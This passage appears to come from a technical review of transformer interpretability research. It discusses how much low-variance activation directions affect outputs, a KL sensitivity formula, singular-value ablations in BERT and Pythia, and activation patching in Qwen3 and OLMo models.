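Picozzi also gives a formula for how much a small change in the activations alters the model's predictions. If δ is the change, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is approximately

½ δ′Gδ

where the matrix G describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Picozzi tested this on 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, and the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.00.

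Under this formula, a direction with little variance can affect the output more than one with a lot. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.001, and another has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. Moving the activations by one standard deviation changes the output by ½ × 100 × 0.001 = 0.05 along the first direction and by ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 along the second. An eigenvalue test would rank the first direction far above the second.

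Variance also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we multiply the activations along one direction by 10 and undo this before the next computation, the variance rises by a factor of 100 and the sensitivity falls by the same factor. Their product and the model's output stay the same. Suitable rescaling could make all the eigenvalues equal and reduce the number of factors to zero. In a standard transformer, this rescaling would require an extra matrix before each normalisation step, so the residual stream's scale is not entirely arbitrary, but the model's behaviour does not determine it.

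Ranking directions by their effect on the output would not give a clear count either. Picozzi finds that the eigenvalues of the output geometry, measured in a standardised version of the final representation, fall roughly as 1/j between ranks 2 and 80. This spectrum, like the activation spectrum, has no gap. Picozzi summarises it with a soft count, Σ λⱼ/(λⱼ + α), which depends on the researcher's choice of α. If 2,048 eigenvalues followed 1/j exactly, the count would be about 53 for α = 0.1 and 306 for α = 0.01.

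Small singular values can also matter in a model's weights. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, removed groups of singular values from the weight matrices of BERT and Pythia. Performance dropped most when they removed values outside the Marchenko-Pastur band, including values below it. Removing the smallest values did more damage after fine-tuning than before.

Staats and colleagues also compared the singular vectors of the weights with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance. In one layer of BERT, singular vectors at both ends of the weight spectrum had a cosine of more than 0.5 with their best-matching eigenvector. A random vector in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of roughly 0.1 with its best match. These results show that the upper noise edge alone is a poor guide to which parts of a weight matrix a model needs. They do not show that low-variance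 activations matter, because they concern how strongly a matrix transmits a direction, not how much the activations vary along it.

Dai and colleagues directly tested how high-variance directions affect the output. They took pairs of sequences that implied different hidden states and copied activations from one sequence's run of Qwen3-1.7B into the other's. Replacing only the first eight principal components at a suitable layer shifted the prediction towards the one the other sequence implied. This is compatible with Salfati's finding that GPT-2 predicts badly with only eight components, because Dai and colleagues left the other 2,040 components in place and the model had only a few symbols to choose from.

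Directions in the same eight components can also have almost no effect on the output. When the model had to combine evidence from many noisy symbols, the prediction based on the latest symbol alone was easy to read from the first eight components, but changing the activations along the directions the probe used hardly affected the output. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the ideal belief accurately, yet replacing the entire activation vector at one token with the vector from another sequence did not move the prediction towards that sequence's belief.

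A model may use information even if replacing one token's vector has no effect, because later layers can still collect the original evidence from earlier tokens. In the first three layers of Qwen3-1.7B, the belief was readable, but replacing one token's vector had no effect when the symbols were noisy. When Dai and colleagues replaced the vectors of several preceding tokens and left the current one alone, the effect grew with the number of tokens replaced, especially in later layers. An ablation study of the directions that a factor test counts would therefore need to change them at many tokens at once.
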